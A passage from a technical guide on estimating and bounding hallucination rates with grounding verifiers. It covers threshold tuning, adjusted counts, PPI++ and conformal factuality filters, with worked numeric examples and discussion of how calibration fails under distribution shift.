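Tuning for zero bias means choosing the threshold at which the verifier's rejection rate on the calibration claims equals the labelled error rate. This reduced the average gap on all four sources, and in 23 of the 24 combinations of source and calibration model. The remaining gap can still be too large to rank models with similar error rates. On CNN/DM it averages 1.9 points, but the labelled error rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.8% and 1.9%, only 1.1 points apart.

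Tuning for balanced accuracy made the average estimate worse on every source. Where 1% of claims are unsupported, one missed error counts as much as 99 mistaken rejections in balanced accuracy. Tuning therefore tends to pick a threshold that rejects many supported claims to catch one or two more errors, which inflates the estimated error rate. When Godbole and Jia calibrated on GPT-3.5's CNN/DM summaries, the average gap reached 37 points. Maximising balanced accuracy and estimating the error rate accurately conflict less when errors are common. On Yelp, tuning for balanced accuracy on any of the four models with error rates of 20% to 27% reduced the gap.

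On average, adjusted counts helped only on MARCO. Calibrating on GPT-3.5's CNN/DM summaries increased the gap from 4.5 to 65.6 points, probably because GPT-3.5 made so few errors that there were very few unsupported claims from which to estimate the TNR. Suppose there are six such claims, the verifier happens to catch only one, and its TPR is 98%. The formula's denominator is then only about 0.15, so a 16% rejection rate for another model becomes an estimated error rate of about 95%. Something similar evidently happened here, since the largest gap was 86.5 points, exactly the gap produced by assigning a 100% error rate to a model whose labelled rate is 13.5%.

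Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate, but this advice doesn't fully predict which calibrations help. On MARCO, GPT-4 has the lowest error rate (0.6%), and calibrating on it reduced the gap from 16.5 to 5.6 points. Calibrating on GPT-3.5, which has an error rate of 1.9%, increased the gap from 16.0 to 22.9 points. With so few unsupported claims, the result depends heavily on chance. On Recent News, adjusted counts made the estimates worse regardless of the model used for calibration, including one with an error rate of 16%.

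Differences in the TPR between writing models probably explain some of these failures. On Yelp, the published rates imply a TPR of at least 93% for GPT-3.5's claims and at most 61% for Llama-2-70B's. A correction calibrated on GPT-3.5 counts most of the extra rejections as real errors, so it greatly overestimates Llama's error rate.

All of these tests transferred the threshold or correction from one writing model to another within a single source, with the same document type, task and labelling rules. Godbole and Jia did not tune a threshold on news and apply it to Yelp, so their results don't show that zero-bias tuning would still work in a new domain.

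The two kinds of mistake cancel only at a particular mix of claims, so the rejection rate is likely to misstate the unsupported share when that mix changes. In the invented example, if the unsupported share rose from 5% to 20% while the TPR and TNR stayed the same, the rejection rate at the threshold of 0.3 would rise only to 13.6%, whereas adjusted counts would recover the 20% exactly.

### Comparing two writing models

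*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two writing models' results with the TPR and TNR measured on labeled claims from only one of them can reverse the comparison. In one test, Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

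The judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. TPR + TNR − 1, the denominator in the formula, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A small denominator magnifies the effect of any mismatch between the assumed and real error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with an interval for the difference between them. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

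The most reliable method in these tests was PPI++, which starts from the error rate people found in a labelled sample. It adds a fraction of the difference between the verifier's rejection rates on the unlabelled and labelled claims. In the hospital's sample of 300, people found 20% of claims unsupported and the verifier rejected 23%. If the verifier rejected 26% of 10,000 further claims from the same system, the best fraction would be about 0.59, and the estimate would be 20% + 0.59 × 3 points, or about 22%. If the verifier were useless, the fraction would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to 20%.

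PPI++ needs labelled claims from each writing model, so it saves less work than a shared correction is meant to. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overestimated the lead, at about 15 points. These tests used exam answers without source documents, so the errors may differ in size for grounding verifiers, but the formula magnifies a mismatch in the same way in both settings.

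## Calibrating a conformal filter

Unlike the thresholds in the previous section, a conformal filter's threshold comes with a statistical bound. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for language models. The method requires labelled responses from the system in use and a score for each claim. Any score works, including a grounding verifier's.

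### From labelled responses to a threshold

The operator collects n responses, splits them into claims, scores each claim with the verifier, and has people label each one as supported or unsupported. These responses form the calibration set. Like test claims, they must be separate from anything used to train or tune the verifier, including its prompt.

For each response, the operator then finds the lowest threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this value is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim. A response with no unsupported claims gets a value of 0. Here are nine calibration responses with invented scores:

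| Response | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Lowest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.93, 0.90 | none | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.62 | 0.35, 0.12 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.99, 0.84, 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.91, 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| F | 0.96, 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| G | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.30 | 0.74 |
| H | 0.98, 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| I | 0.94, 0.83, 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

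In order, the nine values are 0, 0.04, 0.21, 0.35, 0.49, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.92. The operator picks a target level, 1 − α, and takes the value at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.74.

The filter now deletes every claim scoring 0.74 or lower from a new response. The claims in the stadium answer scored 0.97, 0.71 and 0.04, so the filter would keep only the sentence about the 5,000 people.

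With 50 calibration responses and a target of 90%, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, which rounds up to k = 46, so the threshold is the fifth-highest of the 50 values. Rank 45 is 90% of the way up the list but would give a probability of only 45/51, or 88.2%. If k is larger than n, no value has that rank, and the filter has to delete everything. A target of 95% therefore needs at least 19 calibration responses, and 99% needs at least 99.

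Annotators need to judge each claim only once, not every version of the response that the filter might produce. If the operator needs only the threshold, annotators can start with the highest-scoring claim in each response and work down until they reach an unsupported one. Labelling every claim is still worth the effort because it shows how many supported claims the filter deletes. Presenting the claims in random order keeps annotators from guessing the verifier's scores.

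### Why the bound holds

Let R be the lowest safe threshold of a new response, and let τ be the calibration value at rank k. If no two values are equal, then:

1. P(every kept claim is supported) = P(R ≤ τ)
2. P(R ≤ τ) = P(R is among the k lowest of all n + 1 values)
3. P(R is among the k lowest of all n + 1 values) = k/(n + 1) **(exchangeability)**
4. k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Line 1 holds because the filter deletes every claim that scores τ or less. It therefore removes all the unsupported claims exactly when the highest-scoring unsupported claim scores τ or less.

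For line 2, suppose R is among the k lowest of the n + 1 values. Then at most k − 1 calibration values are below R, so τ, the k-th lowest calibration value, is above R. If R is not among the k lowest, at least k calibration values are below R, so τ is below R.

Line 3 assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n + 1 responses were equally likely to have come in any order. The new response is then equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. Line 4 follows from rounding up, which adds less than 1/(n + 1), so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With n = 50 and a target of 90%, the probability is 46/51, or 90.2%.

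Lines 1, 2 and 4 are true of any set of distinct numbers, so a change of documents or writing model can break only line 3. It did so in the mismatch tests by Chen and colleagues, which the next section describes.

Real scores often tie because language models tend to answer with round numbers such as 0.9. The bound still holds with ties if the filter also deletes claims that score exactly τ, though ties can push the probability above the target and make the filter delete more supported claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's formula keeps claims that score exactly τ, so they add a tiny random number to each score to break ties.

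A verifier that answers only yes or no is the extreme case, with scores of just 1 and 0. With 50 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the threshold reaches 1 if the verifier accepts an unsupported claim in at least five responses, and the filter then deletes everything. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got consistently better results by prompting models for a numeric score than for a yes or no.

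### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Coverage is the share of responses in which every claim the filter keeps is labeled correct. The bound applies to average coverage over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. But in practice the operator draws one set and applies the resulting threshold to every later response.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes how coverage varies when the calibration responses are independent draws from an unchanging stream and no values tie. Each response's lowest safe threshold has a percentile within the whole stream, and these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A filter's coverage is the percentile of its threshold. With 50 responses and rank 46, coverage has the same distribution as the 46th-lowest of 50 independent random numbers drawn uniformly between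 0 and 1.

Across calibration sets of this size, the filter's coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. About 43% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 2% give coverage below 80%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 81% to 97%. If a filter covers only 84% of responses, the cause may be an unlucky calibration set, with no shift or mistake in the procedure.

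In general the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). For a target of 90%, it gives:

| Calibration responses | Rank | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 50 | 46 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 181 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | 451 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as approximately α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many responses. These figures assume that the responses are independent. Fifty responses about ten contracts carry less information than fifty about fifty contracts, so coverage would probably vary more.

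An operator who can't label more responses can choose a higher rank instead. With 50 responses, rank 49 gives coverage of at least 90% in about 97% of calibration sets, compared with 57% for rank 46. The higher rank also raises the threshold, so the filter deletes more supported claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments show this variation. They labelled GPT-4's responses to 50 inputs from each of three datasets, then split each set in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and measuring coverage on the other. Average coverage was close to the target, but coverage on individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The theory predicts 7 to 11 points for targets between 80% and 90%, and some of that comes from measuring coverage on only 25 responses. Coverage measured on a small test set can therefore be far from the target even when the filter works as intended.

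### Labels, averages and merged text

The bound applies only to correctness as the labeller defines it, and Mohri and Hashimoto point out that users can choose any definition. In their own experiments, they checked claims with Google and counted subjective statements as correct. Such labels record whether a claim is true, so calibrating a grounding verifier on them would give a bound on truth rather than on support by the source.

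Labels from a language model add another gap. Chen and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model, but the students' disagreement on 27% of the claims also suggests that the labeling standard was loose.

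Small labelling errors add up over a response. Suppose a careful reader would reject 2% of the claims that the labeller marks as supported. If these errors are independent, a filtered response with ten such claims would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Labelling errors alone would therefore exceed the 10% of faulty responses that a 90% target allows.

The bound is also an average over responses, so it doesn't apply to each topic or user separately. Likewise, 90% coverage doesn't mean that a particular response has a 90% chance of being correct.

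Because the bound applies to whole responses, it is much stricter for long ones. If 20 claims survive and errors are independent, 90% coverage allows only about one in 200 surviving claims to be unsupported. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a looser version that requires at least a chosen share of the kept claims to be correct. They tried 70% for biographies, 80% for mathematics and 90% for search questions. This version removed fewer claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto considered the gains small.

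Finally, the bound applies to a list of claims, but most users read prose. A language model usually merges the claims that survive filtering into a paragraph, and the proof assumes that the model adds and drops nothing when it does so. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list next to the paragraph so that users can check one against the other.

### Empty responses and lost claims

The method has to count an empty response as correct, because every response needs a safe threshold, including a response whose claims are all wrong. But the filter can then reach its target by deleting every claim.

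In the example with nine responses, raising the target has this effect:

| Target | Threshold | Supported claims kept (of 21) | Empty responses (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.66 | 18 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 16 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | none high enough | 0 | 9 |

Response H causes most of the loss at 90%. It contains an unsupported claim that scored 0.92, and a threshold high enough to remove that claim also removes most of the supported claims in the other responses.

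Empty responses also make coverage look better than it does to a reader. All the errors are in responses that still contain something, so the share of those with an unsupported claim is

(1 − coverage) / (share of responses that are not empty).

If coverage is 90% but half of the responses are empty, one in five of the remaining responses contains an unsupported claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto's examples show that filtering can remove most or all of an answer. At a target of 80%, the filter removed every claim from GPT-4's biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the system recommended a search engine instead. It cut a paragraph about Zelma Wilson to one sentence saying that she was an American architect. Most biographies lost about half their claims. Filtering raised coverage, the share of fully correct biographies, from about 25% to 80%. For search questions, it raised coverage by about 15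 points while removing a quarter of the claims. For mathematics, it raised coverage by a similar amount while removing a tenth of the claims.

Those removal figures count wrong claims as well as correct ones. Retention, the share of correct claims that remain after filtering, is a more direct measure of what the filter loses. Chen and colleagues report it as "power", together with the share of non-empty responses and the coverage among those responses. They tested targets from 75% to 95% on Wikipedia biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. At high targets, empty or uninformative responses made the filter much less useful. On the biographies, retention was low with every type of scorer they compared.

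They also checked whether a filtered response still contained enough correct information to answer the question. An operator would benefit from running the same check, because a filter can keep most of the supported claims and still delete the one the user asked for. Some responses fail this check because the writing model's original response lacked the needed information, which a filter can't add.

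### What a weak verifier costs

The bound still holds with a useless verifier, because the new response's value is still equally likely to have any rank, but the filter removes more supported claims. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) notes that the usefulness of any conformal method's results depends mostly on the score.

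A conformal filter can remove many supported claims along with the unsupported ones. Suppose every response has ten claims, two of them unsupported, and the scores of unsupported claims are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. To remove both unsupported claims from 90% of responses, the threshold must be √0.9, or about 0.95. The filter then also removes any of the eight supported claims that score below 0.95.

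| AUROC of the verifier | Coverage | Retention | Empty responses | Non-empty responses with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random scores) | 90% | 5% | 59% | 24% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 63% | under 1% | 10% |

(For an AUROC of 0.80, each supported claim's score is the highest of four random numbers between 0 and 1, and for 0.95 it is the highest of 19. All scores are independent, and the calibration set is large.)

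Coverage is the same in every row, so operators can't use it to tell these verifiers apart. Even the verifier with an AUROC of 0.95 loses more than a third of the supported claims. The threshold depends on the unsupported claims that score highest, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. A verifier that ranks most claims well but occasionally gives an unsupported claim a very high score could therefore do badly in a conformal filter. Operators should choose between verifiers by comparing their retention at the intended target, using labelled responses from outside the calibration set.

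Conformal filters that meet the same target can remove very different shares of claims. In *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) filtered biographies with a target of 85%, which both of the filters compared here met. A filter based on a language model's own confidence removed 86.8% of the claims. Their filter, which scored claims by their similarity to retrieved passages and those passages' similarity to the question, removed 8.9%. Some of this gap may come from the responses themselves, since Feng and colleagues note that a system that answers from retrieved documents makes fewer errors before filtering.

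Their score also measures relevance more than support. For a question about taking Tylenol after a cocktail, the filter deleted a correct claim because it didn't address the question and so scored low. Similarity could also give a false claim a high score. For example, a false claim that a contract's notice period is 90 days closely resembles a clause that sets it at 30. If the calibration set contained such errors, the threshold would rise to remove them, and the filter would also delete many correct claims.

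Training the score specifically to retain correct claims can help. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, studied multi-step reasoning, where the filter must also delete any claim that depends on a deleted one. At targets above 90%, hand-designed scores removed up to 60% of the correct claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead trained a simple model to combine several features of each claim, using a smooth approximation of the whole filtering procedure. With the trained score, the filter kept up to 141% more correct claims on mathematics problems and up to 61% more on a broader set. They then calibrated the score with the usual procedure, so the bound still applied.

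Using a larger model as the scorer is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that retention improved with scorer size among Llama models but not among SmolLM2 models, and that larger Qwen3 models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. On biographies, a small document-level entailment model matched or beat prompted language models with less than a hundredth of the computation, but on mathematics the language models retained more correct claims. Giving the scorer the source text raised retention for every model they tested this on, and the gain for Qwen3-4B was largest at high targets.

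## What happens when calibration data do not match the inputs in use

When the documents, the model writing the responses or the labelling standard changes, the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the conformal bound on coverage no longer applies. A filter calibrated to cover 90% of responses may still do so, or it may cover far fewer. How much coverage drops depends on how the new inputs differ from the calibration data, and many obvious differences have no effect on coverage.

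### How much coverage can fall

Suppose an operator has already set a threshold τ, and 90% of responses in the calibration stream have a lowest safe threshold R at or below τ. The filter's coverage on that stream is then 90%. On new inputs, coverage is again the share of responses with R at or below τ, so the loss of coverage is

P(R ≤ τ) − Q(R ≤ τ),

where P is the distribution of the calibration stream and Q is the distribution of the inputs in use.

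The total variation distance between the two distributions limits this loss. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the distance as

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A can be any event and "sup" means the largest value that the difference reaches or approaches. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single response always reveals which of them it came from. Since "R ≤ τ" is one of the possible events, coverage can't change by more than the distance. If the distance is 0.05, a filter with 90% coverage on the calibration stream has between 85% and 95% on the new inputs.

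The same distance between the calibration data and the inputs in use causes a larger proportional increase in faulty responses when the target is stricter. A five-point loss raises the share of faulty responses from 10% to 15% if the target is 90%, and from 1% to 6% if it is 99%.

The distance is nearly useless when measured on whole documents. News articles and radiology reports are easy to tell apart, so the distance between them is close to 1, and the limit allows coverage to fall to zero. But coverage depends on a response only through R, so if R had the same distribution for news and radiology, the filter would cover both equally well, however different the texts were. The distance between the two distributions of R can't exceed the distance between the distributions of the full data, because every event that concerns R is also an event that concerns the full response and its labels.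 *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same fact about scores in its proofs.

Here are two invented distributions of R:

| Lowest safe threshold | Calibration | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no unsupported claim) | 40% | 25% |
| Above 0, up to 0.50 | 30% | 45% |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.74 | 20% | 15% |
| Above 0.74 | 10% | 15% |

If the values within each row are spread the same way in calibration and in use, the total variation distance is 20 points. The event whose probability differs most is that R is either 0 or between 0.50 and 0.74, which has a probability of 60% in calibration and 40% in use. But no filter threshold corresponds to this event, because a threshold only separates low values from high ones. The largest difference at any single cutoff, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is 15 points, at 0. At a threshold of 0.74, coverage falls by only 5 points, from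 90% to 85%, and at 0.50 it doesn't change.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which are generally tighter than those based on total variation. In one of its examples, the total variation bound becomes too loose to guarantee anything, while the new bound still allows an interval with 90% coverage.

An operator can rarely calculate any of these distances. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the probability densities. R also depends on which claims are unsupported, so estimating its distribution requires labelled responses from the new inputs, and an operator with enough of them can measure coverage directly. The limit still helps an operator judge which changes matter. A new topic or style does not lower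 coverage by itself, but coverage falls if more responses contain an unsupported claim that scores above the threshold.

### Calibration data from several sources

The argument so far takes the threshold as given and assumes a single calibration stream. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) analyses the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold, without assuming anything about how the calibration examples and the new example are distributed or whether they are independent.

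Their method is to swap the new response with each calibration response in turn. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the joint distribution of the n + 1 values of R unchanged. Otherwise, let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the joint distributions before and after swapping the new response with response i. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

If the responses are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the distance between the distribution of R for response i and that for the new response. Suppose 75 of 100 calibration responses come from the writing model in use, and the other 25 come from an older model whose distribution of R is 0.1 away from the current model's. Then dᵢ is at most 0.19 for each older response and 0 for the rest, so coverage can fall short of the target by at most 25 × 0.19/101, or 4.7 percentage points.

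The result applies more widely than the simple limit but is not always tighter. If all 100 calibration responses come independently from one stream at a distance of 0.05, the formula bounds the loss at nearly 10 points. The simple limit bounds it at 5, because that limit holds for every threshold calibration could produce and so also for the loss averaged over those thresholds.

Barber and colleagues also prove a matching upper limit, so a small mismatch can't raise coverage far above the target either. Without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether coverage will be too high or too low, and no method can guarantee coverage if the new data bear no resemblance to the calibration data.

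### A valid average over the wrong mix

Coverage can fall sharply even if every new input is of a kind that the calibration set contains. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about staff policies (80% of requests) and supplier contracts (20%). The operator calibrates a filter on a large random sample of all requests, with a target of 90%. At the resulting threshold, 5% of the filtered policy answers and 30% of the filtered contract answers still contain an unsupported claim. The overall failure rate is

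0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%,

so the filter meets its target. If the company then gives the assistant to its legal department, which asks only about contracts, coverage is 70%.

| Share of contract questions | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

The verifier scores each contract answer as it did before, and a reader would label each one the same way. Coverage for contracts was 70% from the start, but this was not visible in the average over contract and policy answers. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limitation of their method.

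Coverage falls by exactly 20 points here, which is within the total variation limit. Policy and contract answers differ by 25 points in how often they fail, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.25. One-fifth of the calibration mix is contract answers, so its distance from contract answers alone is 0.8 times as large, or at least 0.20.

A conformal filter for biographies showed a milder form of this problem in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024). Its overall coverage was close to the target, but its coverage within subgroups missed it.

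Collecting more calibration data from the same mix of domains doesn't help and can make failure more likely. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) tested search across several domains, each with its own limit on contamination. A single conformal threshold calibrated on all domains together broke the limit for SciFact in all 1,000 resampled calibrations, and the limit for NFCorpus, a medical search dataset, in 53% of them. Breaches became more frequent as the calibration set grew. A small calibration set sometimes gives a threshold that happens to be strict enough for a hard domain, but as the set grows, the threshold settles at the value that suits the average. The test covered only retrieval, but a claim filter with a pooled threshold would behave the same way.

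### Calibrating on GPT-4's claims

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration claims come from a different model from the one that wrote the answers being filtered. Small open models answered questions from reference texts on three datasets: Wikipedia biographies, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH-1K) and 1,000 search questions (NQ-1K). The team chose the filter's threshold using either a mismatched calibration set of 50 items of human-labelled GPT-4 output from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, or a matched set of the open model's own responses to 50 randomly selected questions.

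The comparison used three open models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and SmolLM2-360M-Instruct. In each run, the same model wrote the responses and scored the claims. The experiments also included scorers built on entailment models.

With Qwen3-4B, calibrating on GPT-4's claims could push coverage below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was large on MATH-1K. Coverage stayed at or above the target with some of the entailment scorers, but this was a poor kind of robustness because they kept far fewer of the correct claims. If GPT-4's unsupported claims score high, the threshold will be too strict for the new responses, and the filter will reach its target by deleting most of their content.

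This robustness did not hold when the writing model changed. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, coverage frequently missed the target on all three datasets, and the entailment scorers that had looked robust with Qwen3-4B did worse. With SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, the failures were most common on NQ-1K and MATH-1K. The entailment models were presumably the same in every run, so the difference must have come from the responses they were scoring. An operator therefore can't assume that a scorer that is robust with one writing model will be robust with another. Chen and colleagues conclude that the calibration data must come from the same writing model and scorer as the system in use.

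The direction of these results is believable, but their size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues plot coverage but do not give the shortfalls as numbers. Each calibration set has only 50 items, so coverage varies with a standard deviation of about 4 points even when the data match. The GPT-4 set is also a single fixed sample, so an unlucky draw could account for a shortfall of several points. At a target of 95%, the threshold is the second-highest of 50 values, so one or two unusual GPT-4 responses can determine it.

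The two calibration sets differed in who labelled the claims as well as in which models wrote them. People labelled GPT-4's claims by checking them with Google, while gpt-5-nano labelled the open models' claims. Part of the shortfall could therefore come from a different standard of correctness, which is concept shift, or from labelling errors.

The large shortfall on MATH-1K is also the least relevant to document checking. Its reference texts were background notes that gpt-5-nano wrote for each problem, and a claim in a solution may follow only after several steps of calculation. The biographies are closer to a grounding verifier's work, since each came with the person's Wikipedia page.

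The experiment changed the model that wrote the claims but kept the subject the same, so it is good evidence that replacing a writing model can invalidate a threshold. It doesn't show how much coverage an operator would lose by calibrating on news and then filtering medical reports.

### Adding false claims to the responses

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the calibration set clean and put more errors into the test responses. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with distractors, which are plausible false claims. To make each distractor, they gave a language model the question, the reference text and the original claim, and had it rewrite the claim to resemble a mistake the model might make. If the model then judged that it could not have produced the new claim itself, they generated another.

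Coverage fell sharply as the share of distractors rose, on all three datasets and with all three scoring models (the SmolLM2 model here was the larger 1.7-billion-parameter version). On mathematics, coverage dropped quickly even with 10% distractors, probably because a small change to a number can make a step wrong. Setting a very high target recovered some of the coverage, but the filter then deleted many more correct claims.

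A conformal filter is sensitive to extra errors because one surviving error makes the whole response count as a failure. The effect doesn't require the new errors to be unusually convincing. Consider again the previous section's invented responses with ten claims, two of them unsupported, where a threshold of about 0.95 gives 90% coverage. Replacing some of the eight supported claims with unsupported ones that score like the first two has this effect:

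| Supported claims replaced | Unsupported claims per response | Coverage at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 90% |
| 1 of 8 | 3 | 85% |
| 2 of 8 | 4 | 81% |
| 4 of 8 | 6 | 73% |

The verifier's TPR and TNR are the same in every row, so only the prevalence changes. Coverage would fall further if the added claims also scored higher than natural errors, as convincing distractors might.

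The distractor tests show how the filter behaves under stress, but they don't estimate how much coverage a live system is likely to lose. The team chose convincing distractors, and few systems would suddenly get a quarter of their previously correct claims wrong. The selection step also checked whether the rewritten claims were plausible, without checking that they were false. A few may still have been true, and if the team counted those as errors, the measured coverage would be too low.

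*On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* describes a similar test that uses deliberately hallucinated claims to mildly violate exchangeability. Language-model scores based on the reference text were generally more robust and retained more correct claims, while entailment scores let through the smallest share of false ones. Which scorer is most robust thus depends partly on the measure, since a scorer can let through few false claims simply by giving most claims low scores.

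### Adding distractors to the calibration set

An operator who expects more errors could add some to the calibration set in advance. Chen and colleagues tested this with 25% distractors in the test responses and 10%, 25% or 50% in the calibration responses. With 10%, coverage remained far below the target. With 25%, the same share as in the test responses, coverage rose to about the target, as the theory predicts when calibration and test responses are produced in the same way. With 50%, the filter was more cautious than necessary.

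Using the same share of distractors in the calibration and test sets restored coverage, but many more responses came out empty than when neither set contained distractors. The loss was even greater on mathematics, and filtered responses to the search questions were frequently empty. Distractors with high scores raise the threshold, and if the scorer can't tell them from correct claims, the filter removes both.

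The invented responses show how large this loss can be even when the distractors aren't especially convincing. For the verifier with an AUROC of 0.80, replacing two of the eight supported claims in both sets raises the threshold from about 0.95 to 0.97, which brings coverage back to 90%. But the filter then keeps only 10% of supported claims, down from 19%, and 48% of responses end up empty, up from 17%. Among the responses that aren't empty, 19% contain an unsupported claim, compared with 12% before.

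The remedy also depends on the true share of distractors in practice, which Chen and colleagues note is unknown. If the operator's guess is too low, coverage falls short of the target, and if it is too high, claims are deleted for no benefit. Even the right share would not be enough if real errors scored differently from the synthetic ones, because the threshold depends on how errors score.

### How convincing the unsupported claims are

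Two studies of grounding detectors show that these scores can depend strongly on the source of the errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested a verifier that judged whether a cited passage supports a claim. When the calibration and test data both came from QASA, a set of questions about scientific papers, the conformal procedure reached 92% coverage against a 90% target, with only 25 calibration examples. A simple percentile of the calibration scores, without the conformal correction for sample size, gave 85%.

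The unsupported examples in QASA were easy to detect because each paired a claim with another passage from the same paper. The verifier gave them an average score of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for SciFact claims that people had labelled as unsupported. Real citation errors often point to a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, so they resemble SciFact's examples more than QASA's. A threshold that excludes QASA's unsupported examples may therefore let through many real errors. We can't tell how many from the averages alone, because that depends on how many scores are above the threshold. For this reason, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* treats its coverage result only as a demonstration on data that match the calibration data.

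Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, calibrated a detector separately on several datasets, aiming to flag at least 95% of unsupported responses. The detector combined text similarity, an entailment model and a word-level comparison, and a higher score meant that a response was more likely to be unsupported. The calibrated threshold was 0.474 on Natural Questions, where the wrong answers came from other questions, but only 0.060 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote them.

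Sinha didn't apply either threshold to the other dataset, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. HaluEval's unsupported responses averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the Natural Questions threshold would flag only about 16% of them, instead of 95%. The supported responses in Natural Questions averaged 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the HaluEval threshold would flag about 95% of them, along with practically all the unsupported ones.

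This detector used only unsupported responses for calibration, so a change in how common they are would not affect its bound, but a change in how convincing they are still does. The estimate is an extreme case because swapped answers are so easy to detect that the detector separated them completely from the correct answers. On HaluEval, even the correctly calibrated threshold flagged every supported response.

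### Tests across subjects

No published study appears to have calibrated a grounding filter on medical documents and measured its coverage on legal ones, or the reverse. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested conformal prediction on exam questions from 16 subjects in business, medicine and computer science, using LLaMA-13B, an early open model. For each question, the method gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The actual rate, called coverage, was close to 90% when they calibrated and tested on the same subject. It fell to about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. The deviations were smaller between related subjects on which the model was similarly accurate,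 such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. These figures are averages over 100 random splits, so an unlucky calibration sample is unlikely to explain the seven-point loss. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the standard method had lower coverage than the paper's repaired version when subjects changed.

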